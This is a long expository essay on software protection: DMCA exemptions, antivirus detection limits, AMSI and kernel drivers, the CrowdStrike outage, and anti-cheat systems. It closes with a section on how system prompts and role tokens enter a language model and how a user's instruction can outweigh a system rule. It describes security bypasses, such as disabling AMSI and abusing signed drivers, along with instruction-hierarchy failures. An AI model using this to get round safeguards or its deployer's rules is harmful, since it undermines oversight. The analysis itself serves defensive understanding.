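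The statute contains permanent exceptions, including narrow ones for encryption research, security testing and making programs work together. Every three years the Librarian of Congress also grants temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. One lets owners of some games get past an authentication check after the publisher has shut down the server, but only if the essential content is already on the player's machine.

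These temporary exemptions cover the act of circumvention but not the supply of tools. Consumer groups object that customers may therefore have a right to remove protection without anyone being allowed to sell them the tools to do so. They also object that the law can block uses that copyright would allow, such as taking a short clip from a film for a review, unless an exemption covers them. Defenders of the law usually argue that publishers would release less in digital form if anyone could openly sell tools for removing the protection.

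In the 2024 round, researchers asked for an exemption to test generative AI systems for bias and other harmful behaviour. The Register advised against it, largely because the obstacles the researchers described, such as suspended accounts, came from the AI companies' terms and practices rather than from section 1201. The Librarian followed that advice.

Security researchers complain that the law discourages them from examining software that millions of people run. In 2001 Felten's group withdrew a conference paper on weaknesses in music watermarks after the recording industry warned of legal action, and presented it months later. A temporary exemption for good-faith security research has since removed some of the risk. The cryptographer Matthew Green and the engineer Andrew Huang challenged section 1201 as a restriction on free speech, but in 2024 a federal appeals court rejected their argument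 that the law was unconstitutional on its face.

The researchers' best example is a set of music CDs that Sony BMG sold in 2005. When a customer played one on a Windows PC, it installed copy protection software that altered the results the kernel returned to other programs, to hide the software's files. Some malware soon used the same software to hide itself. Felten and a student, Alex Halderman, had found the problem weeks before another researcher made it public, but had delayed disclosing it while they consulted lawyers about the DMCA. Antivirus companies then had to decide whether to remove a record company's product from their customers' computers, and Microsoft announced that its security software would do so.

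## Antivirus software and the move into and out of the kernel

Antivirus software looks for malicious programs on a computer and tries to stop them before they do damage. Its makers have an advantage over sellers of DRM because the machine's owner usually wants the software to work. It can still fail if it examines a malicious program and classifies it as harmless, or if the program disables or avoids it. Extra privilege does a lot to prevent tampering but much less to make classification more accurate.

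### The limit on detection

Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved that no program can distinguish viruses from all other programs without error. Cohen defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by changing them to include a possibly altered copy of itself.

A perfect virus detector can't exist. If someone had one, D, a virus writer could write a program that runs D on its own code and infects other programs only if D's answer is "not a virus". If D's answer is "virus", the program never infects anything, so it isn't a virus and D is wrong. If D's answer is "not a virus", the program infects others, and D is wrong again.

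Watching what programs do, instead of examining their code, doesn't avoid the problem. Cohen's example is a compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself counts as a virus under the definition, and whether it behaves like one depends on its input. A detector would have to judge that input by its appearance, which leads to the same contradiction. Cohen's journal version, *Computer Viruses* (1987), concludes more broadly that defence against viruses is infeasible in large classes of systems.

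The proof rules out only a detector that never makes a mistake. Cohen pointed out that someone can write a detector for any particular virus, but can also write a virus that evades any particular detector. Antivirus makers therefore accept some missed viruses and some false alarms. Evans (2017) writes in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless". Cohen suggested reporting events that are rare in normal use when they pass a threshold, but saw that an attacker who knows the threshold can stay below it.

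The contradiction holds at any privilege level, whether D runs in the suspect program, in the kernel or on another computer. Moving a detector into the kernel may give it better information and make it harder to switch off, but it will still make mistakes. Even a far better detector would be useless if it ran where malware could change its answer.

### Scanning inside the watched program

The oldest way to find malware is to search files for patterns that appear in known examples. Microsoft's *How the Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI) helps you defend against malware* describes how malware authors evaded this by disguising their scripts, which are programs that a computer runs directly from their text. Antivirus makers programmed their products to undo the simpler disguises, so malware authors switched to disguises that the products couldn't undo. The makers then searched for signs of the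 disguise itself. That fails when the disguise looks like something an ordinary script would contain, because the product would then block too many harmless scripts.

Software that runs a script eventually needs the plain version, however heavily the script is disguised. Microsoft's Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI), introduced with Windows 10, lets antivirus products scan that version. Just before a program such as PowerShell, Windows's main scripting tool, runs a script, it passes the text to the installed antivirus product, then runs or refuses the script based on the product's verdict. AMSI also covers scripts that a user types in or that exist only in memory, where there is no file to scan.

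Office uses AMSI a little differently for macros, which are small programs embedded in documents. Office lets the macro start and logs the powerful Windows functions it uses. When the macro attempts something on a list of high-risk actions, Office pauses it and sends the log to the antivirus program. If the program judges the macro malicious, Office closes the session.

Eric Lawrence, who works on Microsoft's antivirus product, Defender, explains AMSI's advantage in text/plain's *Defensive Technology* (2024). A kernel driver that monitors files and processes has too little context, and a scanner that checks downloaded files scans them while they are still disguised. AMSI receives the content when it is easiest to judge. However, the host program has to choose to call AMSI and then act on the verdict. Web browsers, for instance, don't call it for the scripts on web pages, because they already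 confine those scripts tightly and scanning would reduce performance.

Many products also place hooks in other programs. The product loads a library into each new process and diverts selected system functions, so that calls to them pass through the product's own code first. Watkiss, in *Standing on the Windows platform, waiting for change*, says the security company Sophos does this because hooks show which functions a program uses and with what data, even when malware has inserted itself into a legitimate program. Watkiss objects that Windows' own tracing system leaves out some of the data and only reports events asynchronously, so it can't hold an action back until the product has decided whether to allow it.

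AMSI calls and hooks share a weakness with license checks, because malicious code already running in the process has the same rights as they do. It can interfere with the scan request or with the step that acts on the result. It can also remove a hook or reach the kernel without going through it. Antivirus products add code to protect their hooks and detect attempts to bypass them, but that code has no more privilege than the malware.

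Microsoft once received a vulnerability report that a script could switch off AMSI in the process running it. Raymond Chen (2024), in *It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway*, answered that the script would first have to get past AMSI. He compared the report to a complaint that a burglar already inside the house can open the front door. Chen regards an antivirus product's failure to recognise the disabling script as a quality problem for the product's maker.

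That is fair, but Cohen's proof means every product will miss something. If the scanner had enough privilege to be safe from the script, a miss would let one malicious script through. With AMSI, the missed script can also disable scanning for everything that follows in that process.

AMSI still stops many attacks. Lawrence notes that most ways of tampering with it require an attacker to have at least partly compromised the computer already, and that a major goal of AMSI is to prevent that initial compromise. When a user is tricked into opening a malicious download, AMSI scans it before any of its code has run, so the malware has had no chance to interfere with the scan.

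### What Microsoft undertakes to repair

Under its rules for security updates, Microsoft intends to issue an update or guidance if a flaw defeats the purpose of a security boundary or security feature and is severe enough. It considers other flaws for a future version of Windows.

One of the boundaries lies between processes, so a program shouldn't be able to tamper with another process without authorization. There is no boundary within a process, where AMSI's calls and the hooks are. AMSI isn't on the published list, and anything not on the list is by default not a boundary. Chen calls AMSI a defence-in-depth measure and says it "is not a security boundary".

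Microsoft says it leaves such features out of its regular updates because a bypass poses no direct risk by itself. The attacker must also find a flaw in a real boundary or trick a user. This is a sensible way to decide which repairs are urgent, but it is less reassuring to a customer, because tricking a user is one of the most common ways to break in.

### Both sides in the kernel

Antivirus makers put parts of their products in the kernel long before AMSI. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) lists the reasons. A kernel driver can observe the whole system and can load early enough to catch malware that starts before ordinary programs. It may also be faster, especially with heavy network traffic. It is also harder to disable, and vendors want their products to keep running even when an attacker has administrator rights.

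In the early 2000s, many antivirus products worked by changing the kernel itself. They often changed the system-call table, which the kernel uses to find the right function for each request from user mode. An antivirus maker could replace an entry so that requests to open a file went through its scanner. Rootkits, malicious programs that hide themselves by falsifying what the system reports, changed the same table. Rootkits and antivirus software had equal privilege, and a mistake by either could crash the machine.

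In 2005 Microsoft added Kernel Patch Protection, usually called PatchGuard, to 64-bit versions of Windows. It checks important parts of the kernel at irregular intervals and halts the computer if it finds a change. PatchGuard runs in the kernel with no more privilege than the drivers it is meant to restrain, so Microsoft relied on obfuscation to make it hard to find and remove. In that respect it resembles Chang and Atallah's guards.

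PatchGuard also stopped antivirus makers from changing the kernel. In 2006, as Microsoft prepared to release Windows Vista, McAfee and Symantec objected publicly, McAfee in a full-page newspaper advertisement. They argued that determined attackers would bypass PatchGuard while honest companies obeyed it, and that Microsoft, which had begun selling its own security products, was shutting out competitors. Other companies, including Sophos, thought they could manage without changing the kernel. Under pressure from the European Commission, Microsoft kept PatchGuard but agreed to provide official interfaces for some of what vendors had been doing unofficially. These arrived with an update to Vista in 2008.

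Through these interfaces, the kernel notifies a driver when a process starts or when a program tries to access another process, and the driver can often block the action. *An Empirical Assessment of Endpoint Security Systems Against Advanced Persistent Threats* (2021) describes Defender as relying on these notifications and on tracing built into the kernel, because PatchGuard does not allow changes to the system-call table. An attacker needs high privileges on the machine to blind these sensors, whereas code with no special rights can interfere with a hook in its own process.

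Microsoft also restricted which drivers could load. From Vista onwards, 64-bit Windows required kernel drivers to carry a digital signature from an identifiable maker, and since 2016 most new ones have needed Microsoft's own signature. According to Trend Micro's *The Evolution of Windows Kernel Threats*, signing and PatchGuard together made kernel rootkits expensive to develop, and only a few groups of attackers still had the skill to use them. Windows 8 then let an antivirus driver start before other drivers. According to Microsoft's documentation, this driver evaluates the others as the computer boots, and its evaluations help determine whether the kernel loads them.

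The parts of an antivirus product that run in user mode needed protection too, so Windows 8.1 introduced protected processes for them. The vendor's early driver contains details of the certificates the vendor uses to sign its programs, and Windows will start a service signed with one of them as a protected process. Microsoft's *Protecting anti-malware services* explains that the kernel then stops unprotected processes from inserting code into the service. This lets a program in user mode withstand other programs that run with the same user's rights. Watkiss considers the protection incomplete because an attacker can still uninstall the product or tamper with its files and settings unless the product itself prevents this.

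Microsoft lists protected processes among the features that don't receive security updates by default. The stated goal of protected processes is only to stop processes without administrator rights.

### Genuine drivers with flaws

A signature shows who made a driver and that nobody has altered it since, but a signed driver can still contain mistakes. An attacker with administrator rights can install an old but genuine driver with a known flaw and exploit it to act with the kernel's privileges. Watkiss notes that a kernel driver can terminate any process, including a protected antivirus service, and that malware campaigns commonly use drivers for this purpose.

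Attackers have many flawed drivers to choose from. In 2019 the security company Eclypsium reported more than 40, from at least 20 manufacturers, all with valid signatures. Microsoft maintains a list of drivers that Windows should refuse to load and has enabled it by default since 2022. But the list can include only drivers whose flaws someone has already found, and blocking a driver may disable hardware that people still use. In October 2022 Microsoft acknowledged that many Windows 10 machines had not been receiving updates to the list, a problem that had lasted about three years. Check Point, another security company, reported in 2025 that a single campaign had used more than 2,500 variants of one flawed driver.

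Attackers can misuse a driver even when it works as designed. SC Media's *Researchers find way to weaponize Windows Defender’s own driver* (2026) reports that Check Point's researchers found such a case in a driver that Defender uses to remove stubborn malware. An attacker could use the driver's ability to delete files against security software. Nobody had seen this in a real attack. Microsoft replied that the technique didn't qualify for an immediate fix because it required administrator access.

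That ruling is consistent with Microsoft's refusal to treat the line between administrators and the ordinary kernel as a security boundary. It is hard to reconcile with why antivirus makers run code in the kernel, which is partly to resist attackers who have become administrators.

A privileged scanner also has to open and interpret untrusted files, and a flaw in how it does so may let malware use the scanner's privileges. Petri's *Microsoft Defender Patches Keep Getting Bypassed By New Exploit Variants* covers a series of such flaws in 2026. After Microsoft patched earlier ones, researchers reported another that gave access to files with the rights of SYSTEM, Windows's most powerful built-in account, on fully updated machines.

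### The CrowdStrike failure

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike's security product Falcon crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. Microsoft estimated that this was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of the affected machines belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks.

CrowdStrike had sent out a data file with new detection rules, which Falcon's existing driver read in the kernel. CrowdStrike later explained that the rules referred to 21 input values while the software supplied only 20. The driver tried to read the missing value from beyond the end of the list. Microsoft's analysis of crash reports shows that the driver had first checked whether the address it was about to read was zero, a routine precaution against missing data. The address wasn't zero, but it didn't point to valid memory.

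When an ordinary program makes this mistake, Windows closes only that program. Kernel code can't fail and restart on its own, so Windows halted the whole machine. Falcon's driver also loads while Windows is starting, so many computers crashed again each time they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but staff still had to repair large numbers of machines by hand.

Parametrix, which insures against technology outages, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. Delta Air Lines put its own losses at about $500 million.

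Running in the kernel turned a small programming error into a halted machine, but the error reached millions of machines because CrowdStrike sent the file to every customer at once. Releasing it to a small group first would have revealed the fault with a tiny fraction of the damage. Watkiss argues that companies should release any update to a security product gradually, wherever the product runs, because every such update changes how the system behaves.

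### Microsoft's way out of the kernel

Microsoft met security companies and government officials in September 2024 and announced the Windows Resiliency Initiative that November. The initiative deals with both causes. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) sets out new conditions for its antivirus partners, who must release updates in stages, monitor the results and test their incident response plans. Microsoft also promised a way to build security products that run in user mode, and gave some partners a private preview in July 2025.

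The Windows endpoint security platform became generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026. According to Microsoft's *What's next*, a security product in user mode asks Windows for information about certain kinds of activity and defines which actions to block. The first release covers files, processes, the registry (Windows's central store of settings) and the Object Manager, the part of the kernel that tracks things such as open files and processes. If a product or one of its rules causes trouble during startup, Windows has recovery mechanisms to get the computer running again.

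Enforcement still happens in the kernel. *WESP* (DbgMan, 2026), a pseudonymous researcher's analysis of the platform's code, describes a Microsoft kernel driver that has no detection rules of its own and gets them from vendors' products. The driver compares system events with these rules, notifies the products, and can stop a process from starting or make a file operation fail. It accepts rules only from protected processes that have a special authorization.

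So a vendor's complicated and often-changing code can crash without bringing down Windows, while the kernel still blocks programs. Microsoft wrote the driver in Rust, a programming language that prevents most errors of the kind that crashed Falcon. The driver can still crash, and a serious flaw in it could affect every product that depends on it.

Eight companies have announced products that use the platform. Bitdefender and Sophos plan to release theirs in the last quarter of 2026. CrowdStrike, ESET, SentinelOne, Trellix and TrendAI are due to follow in the first half of 2027, and Microsoft plans a preview version of Defender for the first quarter of that year. *Security products start moving out of the Windows kernel* (Cimpanu, 2026) describes the transition as partial, and CrowdStrike presents the platform as a way to "augment the kernel-level protection" in Falcon.

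The vendors have mostly expressed their reservations as conditions. In 2025 ESET said it was giving Microsoft detailed feedback to make sure customers lost no security or performance. Watkiss had given a long list of what Sophos would need to depend less on drivers, including control over network traffic, a replacement for hooks, a way to block dangerous drivers, and protection that even an administrator could override only through the security product. Microsoft's description of the first release doesn't mention network traffic, which two of Sophos's five kernel drivers handled in 2024.

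Competition is the other worry, as it was in 2006. Microsoft designs the platform and also sells Defender, so it could give its own product better access. Under a 2009 agreement with the European Commission, it has to offer other security companies the same access to Windows that its own products have. Cimpanu thinks Microsoft involved the vendors directly in the design to avoid accusations of favouritism. CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates* quotes Microsoft as saying that the process "has to be equal and transparent". Whether Microsoft treats its competitors equally will be easier to judge once their products and Defender have run on the platform for a while.

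Apple moved faster with macOS. It introduced new security interfaces, gave vendors a year to adopt them, and then removed kernel access for everyone. On Linux, Sophos replaced its own file-scanning driver with an official interface, but had to support both for some time because different versions of Linux adopted the interface at different speeds. Windows vendors can likewise expect to support both old and new approaches as long as they have customers on versions older than Windows 11.

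### Does depth matter?

A security product may be able to leave the kernel, the most privileged part of the system, without becoming weaker. One explanation is that a check's strength depends on who guarantees it rather than how deep it runs. The history of antivirus software supports much of this. A protected process in user mode can withstand ordinary malware because the kernel enforces the separation between them, while a vendor's kernel driver has no advantage over a flawed driver that an attacker has loaded into the same kernel.

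But a guarantor can promise only what it can enforce from a layer the attacker doesn't control. Microsoft won't guarantee even AMSI, its own feature, against code in the same process. The new platform has a similar limit one level further down. Its rules come from protected processes and its driver runs in the ordinary kernel, and Microsoft guarantees neither against administrators. The depth of the layer that enforces the rule therefore still matters, but the security product need not run in that layer.

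For antivirus software, the gap at the administrator level is often tolerable because the administrator is normally on the defender's side, and an attacker has to gain administrator rights first. Game companies also install kernel drivers to catch cheaters, but the cheater may be the administrator of the machine.

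## Anti-cheat software

Anti-cheat software tries to stop players of online games from gaining an unfair advantage by altering the game or reading data the game should hide from them. It uses many of the same techniques as antivirus software, but the attacker is the machine's owner. The University of Birmingham's *Windows kernel defenses aren't enough to stop a lucrative game cheating market* points out that the owner will help the attack succeed.

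The harm from cheating falls on other players. Rutgers University's course notes cite a 2018 survey in which 60% of online players said cheaters had spoiled their experience, 77% said they would probably stop playing if they thought others were cheating, and 37% admitted to cheating. Irdeto, which owns Denuvo, ran the survey and has an interest in making the problem look large.

Most cheats sold for shooting games combine a wallhack with an aimbot. The wallhack shows the player where opponents are, even behind walls. It can do this because the game often keeps opponents' positions in the memory of the player's own computer so that it can draw them when they appear. The aimbot aims the weapon for the player. Early aimbots jumped to the target instantly, but many newer ones imitate human movement so that other players and detection systems are less likely to notice.

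Game companies have one advantage over sellers of DRM, which is that a cheater has to keep connecting to the company's servers, where the company can refuse the account. A pirated film will play indefinitely without the publisher's help. An update to the game or its anti-cheat software can also break a cheat. Cheat sellers therefore have to keep repairing their products, which probably helps explain why they sell them by subscription.

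### From user mode to the security chip

Early anti-cheat programs ran in user mode, alongside the game. They compared the game's files with known good copies, looked for known cheats among the running programs, and tried to block debuggers, which are tools for examining a program as it runs. This worked against people who edited the game's files or used a widely shared cheat. Cheat makers then wrote cheats that ran in the kernel, where they could falsify the information the anti-cheat program received from Windows. Riot Games, which makes *Valorant* and *League of Legends*, later compared running anti-cheat software in user mode to giving cheaters a "twelve-stroke handicap".

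From the mid-2000s, anti-cheat makers put drivers in the kernel too. When another program asks for access to the game's memory, the driver can reduce the access that Windows grants. It can also search the kernel for code that doesn't belong to any properly loaded driver. Microsoft's signing rules help the defender, since a game company can get its driver signed and a cheat maker normally can't. Cheat makers got around the signing rules by exploiting flawed drivers from other companies, as malware authors do. Most anti-cheat drivers also loaded only when the game started, so a cheat could enter the kernel beforehand and remove the evidence.

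Riot closed that gap in 2020 with Vanguard, whose driver loaded while Windows was starting. *Valorant* wouldn't run unless the driver had been running since startup. Vanguard could therefore watch later drivers load and block the ones Riot considered dangerous. FACEIT, which runs competitive leagues for *Counter-Strike* and other games, also loads its driver at startup. Cheat makers could respond with code that runs before Windows, or with separate hardware. Some plug-in cards can read a computer's memory without going through the processor, so a cheater can use one to send the game's data to a second computer that has no anti-cheat software.

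Game companies responded by requiring security features in the PC's hardware and firmware. With Secure Boot, the firmware starts only boot software with an approved signature. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip that holds keys and can record what has loaded. An IOMMU restricts the memory that plug-in devices can reach. Cheat makers now try to fake compliance with these requirements, and some cheaters automate their input with devices that sit between the controller and the game.

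The same features have allowed Riot to offer an on-demand mode for Vanguard. TweakTown's *Vanguard no longer has to run at startup* reports that in this mode, introduced in June 2026, Vanguard runs only while one of Riot's games is open. Tom's Hardware's *Riot Vanguard adds an on-demand mode that stops anti-cheat loading at boot* explains that the latest version of Windows 11 records every driver loaded since startup and keeps the record in the TPM, as a running hash to which software can only add. When a game starts, Vanguard can check this record for anything suspicious that loaded while it was off. Vanguard used to collect this evidence itself by running all the time, but now gets it from a lower layer of the system.

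About 35% of Riot's players already met the conditions for this mode, which include Secure Boot, a TPM, an IOMMU and two Windows features that use a hypervisor to protect the kernel. MobileSyrup quotes Phillip Koskinas, Riot's head of anti-cheat, on the need for a recent version of Windows: "it gets more convenient to cheat the older your operating system is".

Microsoft is preparing something similar for other programs. *Windows 11 Will Soon Grade Your PC's Security* (Fowler, 2026) describes a single pass/fail grade that applications will be able to read, including Battle.net, the launcher for Blizzard's games. The grade has been available in preview since November.

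### What cheats cost

Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues tested in *Anti-Cheat* (2024) whether stronger defences make a difference to cheaters. They chose 11 popular shooting games and wrote 14 experiments, most of which imitated one building block of a cheat, such as changing a game file or inserting code into the running game. They ran each experiment in the game's menu and again during matches, and recorded whether the game blocked it, crashed or banned the test account. They then ranked the games, taking into account both these results and the severity of the punishment.

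*Valorant* came first and *Fortnite* second. *Counter-Strike 2* and *Team Fortress 2* shared ninth place, and *Battlefield 1*, which has almost no anti-cheat software on the player's machine, came last. Privilege didn't fully determine the order. *Overwatch 2*, whose system runs entirely in user mode, came sixth, partly because it bans people for minor offences and requires a new phone number for each account. *Call of Duty: Warzone* has a kernel driver but ranked lower, and the driver detected none of the experiments that involved the kernel.

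The researchers collected prices from 21 websites that sell cheats. The correlation between the strength of a game's defences and the average price of a cheat for it was 0.948, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The number of players had almost no correlation with price (−0.101). For 37 days, the researchers also tracked the status pages where nine sites report whether each cheat is working. On average, cheats for *Valorant* were available 50% of the time, compared with 70% for *Fortnite*, 86% for *Counter-Strike 2* and 98% for *Battlefield 1*. The correlation between the strength of a game's defences and the availability of cheats was −0.765.

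Eleven games is a small sample, and the study can't show that strong defences cause high prices. Players of a fiercely competitive game might pay more for a cheat, and its publisher might also spend more on defences. The status pages are the sellers' own claims. Still, the researchers' explanation that sellers charge more because stronger defences take more work to defeat is plausible.

None of this prevented cheating. Cheats were on sale for all 11 games, and for every game except *Rainbow Six Siege*, at least one cheat stayed available throughout the 37 days. A customer with the right seller could have cheated in *Valorant* the whole time. The average availability of 50% is therefore a better measure of how difficult and expensive cheating was than of whether it was possible.

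Many people pay for cheats. Collins and colleagues found monthly prices from about $10 to $240. To estimate total sales, they assumed that 0.7% to 4% of visits, the usual range for online shops, ended in a purchase at each of 80 sites' average monthly price. That gave $12.8 million to $73.2 million a year, from 30,000 to 174,000 customers a month. The estimate may be too low, because court records showed that one seller had sold 5,848 cheats for a single game in 19 months, while the model's upper limit was 3,699.

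TweakTown's *Video game cheating has grown into an $8.5 billion-a-year industry* (2026) reports a much higher estimate from the publisher Activision. The estimate covers the whole world and includes trade in accounts, whereas the 2024 study counted only cheats sold on sites mostly hosted in Europe and North America. Activision also has a commercial interest in the subject. The two figures differ too much in scope to show how fast the market has grown.

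The study also suggests why these defences work at all against someone who controls the machine. The owner could in theory defeat any driver by running a modified operating system, but cheat sellers need a product that thousands of customers can install on ordinary Windows. Most games also need a fast graphics card, so they are hard to run in a virtual machine. The typical cheater is therefore a much weaker attacker than a machine's owner could be.

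### Are anti-cheat drivers rootkits?

Honest players have to install the same drivers, and many object to giving a game company that much access. Dorner and Klausner (2024), in *If It Looks Like a Rootkit and Deceives Like a Rootkit*, compared four anti-cheat systems with rootkits. They gave one point for each of seven properties:

- evading or deceiving other software
- disguising its own code to hinder analysis
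- starting with the operating system or before it
- letting someone control it remotely
- sending out information about the computer
- manipulating network traffic
- being hard to remove

The paper classified any system that scored at least four points as rootkit-like. FACEIT's anti-cheat scored five, Vanguard four, BattlEye three and Easy Anti-Cheat two. Flame, malware that Kaspersky Lab found in the Middle East in 2012, also scored five.

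All four anti-cheat systems disguise their code and send out information. Dorner and Klausner gave BattlEye its third point, for remote control, because it sends a lot of information to its server. Cheat sellers use license checks because their own software gets pirated, and one of BattlEye's scans looks for connections to the servers that run those checks.

The scores are a rough guide. Every property counts equally, so poor instructions for uninstalling FACEIT's software raise its score as much as starting at boot would. Consent doesn't count, although players install these programs knowingly and malware arrives without permission. Much of the evidence came from cheat developers and others who had reverse-engineered the software, because the companies disclose little. The results also depend heavily on the threshold, since Vanguard's new mode would score three and fall below it without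 the point for starting at boot.

Such a driver can observe everything on the computer, and players have to trust the company's account of what it collects. In 2013 an employee of ESEA, another competitive gaming league, used the league's anti-cheat program to mine bitcoin on thousands of customers' computers. Outsiders can also exploit a flawed driver. In 2022 criminals used the *Genshin Impact* driver to shut down antivirus software before a ransomware attack, and they could install it on machines that had never had the game.

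Anti-cheat software can conflict with other protections too. Dorner and Klausner found that FACEIT told players to turn off memory integrity, the Windows feature that checks kernel code from behind a hypervisor. Riot's on-demand mode requires it to be on. *Watching the Watchers* (Collins, Muench and Chothia, 2025) suggests that a computer is "almost never as secure as when playing Fortnite".

Electronic Arts (EA) replies in *Raising the Bar* (2026) that it uses the kernel because it can't otherwise detect cheats that run outside the game. Its system, Javelin, runs only while a protected game is running and removes itself once the player has uninstalled all protected games. When players complained in 2024 that Vanguard had broken their computers, Riot said that fewer than 0.03% had reported problems. According to PC Gamer's *We have not confirmed any instance of Vanguard bricking anyone's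 hardware*, Riot also investigated a few of the most prominent cases and found that Vanguard wasn't the cause. These answers address reliability and how long the driver runs, but they don't give players a way to check what it does while it runs.

### What the server can do

Some defences need no privilege on the player's computer, because they run on the company's servers. The most reliable is to withhold information. If the server doesn't send an opponent's position until the opponent is about to come into view, a wallhack can't show it any earlier. Riot does this in *Valorant*. The server can't withhold everything. Data takes time to arrive, so the server has to send positions slightly early, or opponents would appear out of nowhere. The player's computer may also need to know roughly where someone is to play the sound of footsteps. The server has to keep working out which players are about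 to see each other, which takes a lot of computation in a large match.

The server can also validate what players do. In a well-designed game, the player's computer sends only inputs, such as "move forward" or "fire", and the server calculates the results. A player who changes the amount of ammunition on their own screen gains nothing, because the server keeps the real count. Many games show movement before the server confirms it, so the server has to tolerate small differences. Validation does little against an aimbot, which sends the same kinds of input as a very good player.

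Companies use statistical checks on the server to detect aimbots, looking for players who react too quickly or aim with improbable accuracy. Valve has reportedly used machine learning for this in *Counter-Strike* since 2017. Collins and colleagues excluded such systems from their tests, so their ranking understates the protection of games that rely on them. They expect cheat makers to adapt by making cheats behave more like people, as aimbot makers already have.

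Honest players outnumber cheaters, which makes false accusations hard to avoid. Suppose 1% of 100,000 players cheat, and a detector catches 90% of cheaters but wrongly flags 1% of honest players. It would flag 900 cheaters and 990 honest players. More than half of the flagged players would be innocent, so the company would need further evidence before banning them. EA gives a false positive rate below 1% for Javelin but doesn't specify whether that is a share of bans or of honest players. With 57.1 million players, the number wrongly flagged could differ by hundreds of thousands between the two interpretations.

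Companies may also delay bans to make it harder for a cheat's maker to find out which action caused the ban and change that part. Dorner and Klausner report that FACEIT flags accounts and typically bans them within a week. The delay also gives sellers time to supply the detected cheat to many more customers, all of whom may lose their accounts. However, known cheaters continue to spoil matches until they are banned.

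The server enforces a ban, so altering the game can't undo it. The weak point is identifying the banned player, who can open a new account in a free game at no cost. Companies therefore also ban hardware, which they identify by details such as disk serial numbers, but the cheater's computer can falsify these details, just as it can for a license check.

### Cheating after the hardware requirements

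EA has published figures for *Battlefield 6*, which came out in October 2025 and required Secure Boot on PCs. In "Battlefield 6", a forum post about the first weeks after launch, EA_Leeuw reports that Secure Boot adoption rose from 62.5% to 92.5% during an earlier public test. The share of matches without cheaters rose from 93.1% to nearly 98% during that test, but EA was also tuning its detection at the time. EA_Leeuw concedes that Secure Boot, like everything else, can be circumvented.

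EA's main measure is the Match Infection Rate, which *Battlefield 6* (2026), an update covering January, defines as the share of matches with at least one confirmed or suspected cheater. The suspicion can rest partly on player reports, which EA doesn't accept as proof. EA also revises the figures as evidence comes in, and its rate for 31 December fell from 3.09% to 2.28% within about a month. The rate is far higher than the share of players who cheat, because one cheater is enough to count a match as infected. If every match had 64 players and cheaters were spread evenly among them, a rate of 3.4% would mean about one cheater for every 1,800 players.

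The rate was about 2% in the week after launch and 3.60% at the end of January. EA attributed part of January's rise to detecting six more "stealth" cheats, so a higher rate can mean better detection as well as more cheating.

In May 2026 EA switched on several new detection features at once, and the rate fell from 5.61% on the 11th to 3.14% on the 19th, according to EA's update for that month. Most cheat makers then began to fake compliance with the game's TPM requirement, and the rate was back at 5.09% by the end of the month. EA had known about this method but tolerated it because faults in some motherboards made honest players fail the same check. It decided to enforce the requirement strictly after a warning period. EA reported that the rate had reached 6.59% by the end of June, before the warnings began.

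Strict enforcement began on 28 August. EA changed how it calculates the rate the same day, after finding that reports against skilled players, especially those who spent most of their time in vehicles, had inflated it. One account had reported virtually everyone it played with. Figures from before and after the change are not directly comparable.

Under the new definition, the rate fell from 4.64% at the start of August to 2.89% on August 25 (Kicevski, 2026, *Battlefield 6's August Match Infection Rate Fell to 2.89%*). Strict enforcement began three days later, so it can't have caused the fall. In September, the rate stayed between 3.27% and 3.64% (Kicevski, 2026, *Battlefield 6 Javelin Anti-Cheat Blocked 439,945 Cheat Attempts in September*). Enforcement may have prevented a rise, but the published figures show no drop that EA could credit to it.

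EA's other numbers are harder to interpret. It blocked 439,945 attempts in September, about a third more than in August, which could reflect more cheating or better blocking. EA also counted 107 of 111 cheat products and related businesses as disrupted, but a single detection notice or temporary outage is enough to qualify.

When strict enforcement began, 98.76% of players already met the requirements in force. EA believes most of the rest were faking compliance or were linked to cheating or automated accounts. It hasn't yet enforced the game's two hypervisor-based requirements, and may apply them only to players who behave suspiciously, or only in ranked matches or official tournaments.

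## System prompts and the instruction hierarchy

License checks, DRM, antivirus products and anti-cheat drivers are code, which a processor executes exactly as written until someone changes it. A rule in a system prompt is ordinary language, and it works only to the extent that training has made the model follow such rules. Developers still use system prompts to specify many behaviors, from a chatbot's tone to its response to someone who mentions suicide. AI companies therefore train models to prioritize these instructions over conflicting ones from users and web pages.

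### How a role label enters a model

Suppose a company's chatbot has a system prompt that tells it to answer in English, and a customer asks for an answer in French. The software around the model puts the two texts into a list of messages and gives each message a role. OpenAI's first Model Spec (2024), a document on how its models should behave that DaoCloud's *Large Language Model Spec* reproduces, specifies that the application, not the model, always sets the role. In a properly written application, the customer can't set it either. The role is therefore well protected, because ordinary software outside the model controls it.

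The software then converts the list into a single sequence of tokens, as OpenAI explains in the guide to its harmony message format. Special tokens reserved for this purpose mark where each message starts and ends, and the role's name becomes just a few more tokens in the sequence, placed right after the start marker. The model receives a start marker, the word "system", the English rule and an end marker, then the customer's request in the same arrangement.

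The model turns every token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, set out this calculation for two conflicting instructions. In each layer, the model multiplies the vector at every position by the same matrices, whoever wrote the text there, to get three new vectors called a query, a key and a value. To prepare the next word of its answer, it compares the query *q* from the last position with the key *k*ₜ of each position *t*, and gives that position a weight:

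αₜ = exp(*q* · *k*ₜ / √*d*) / Σᵤ exp(*q* · *k*ᵤ / √*d*)

Here *d* is the length of the vectors, and the sum runs over all positions. The model then adds up the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. It does this many times in parallel in every layer.

The weights always add up to 1, so the rule and the request draw their weight from the same total. If the tokens of the English rule have a combined weight of 0.1 and those of the French request 0.5, the request will usually influence the result more. The formula has no term for the role. The markers matter only because earlier layers can mix information about them into the vectors of the words that follow, and training determines how much difference this makes. Zeng and colleagues show a case in which the model began its answer in French, with its attention concentrated on the user's text, especially in the later layers.

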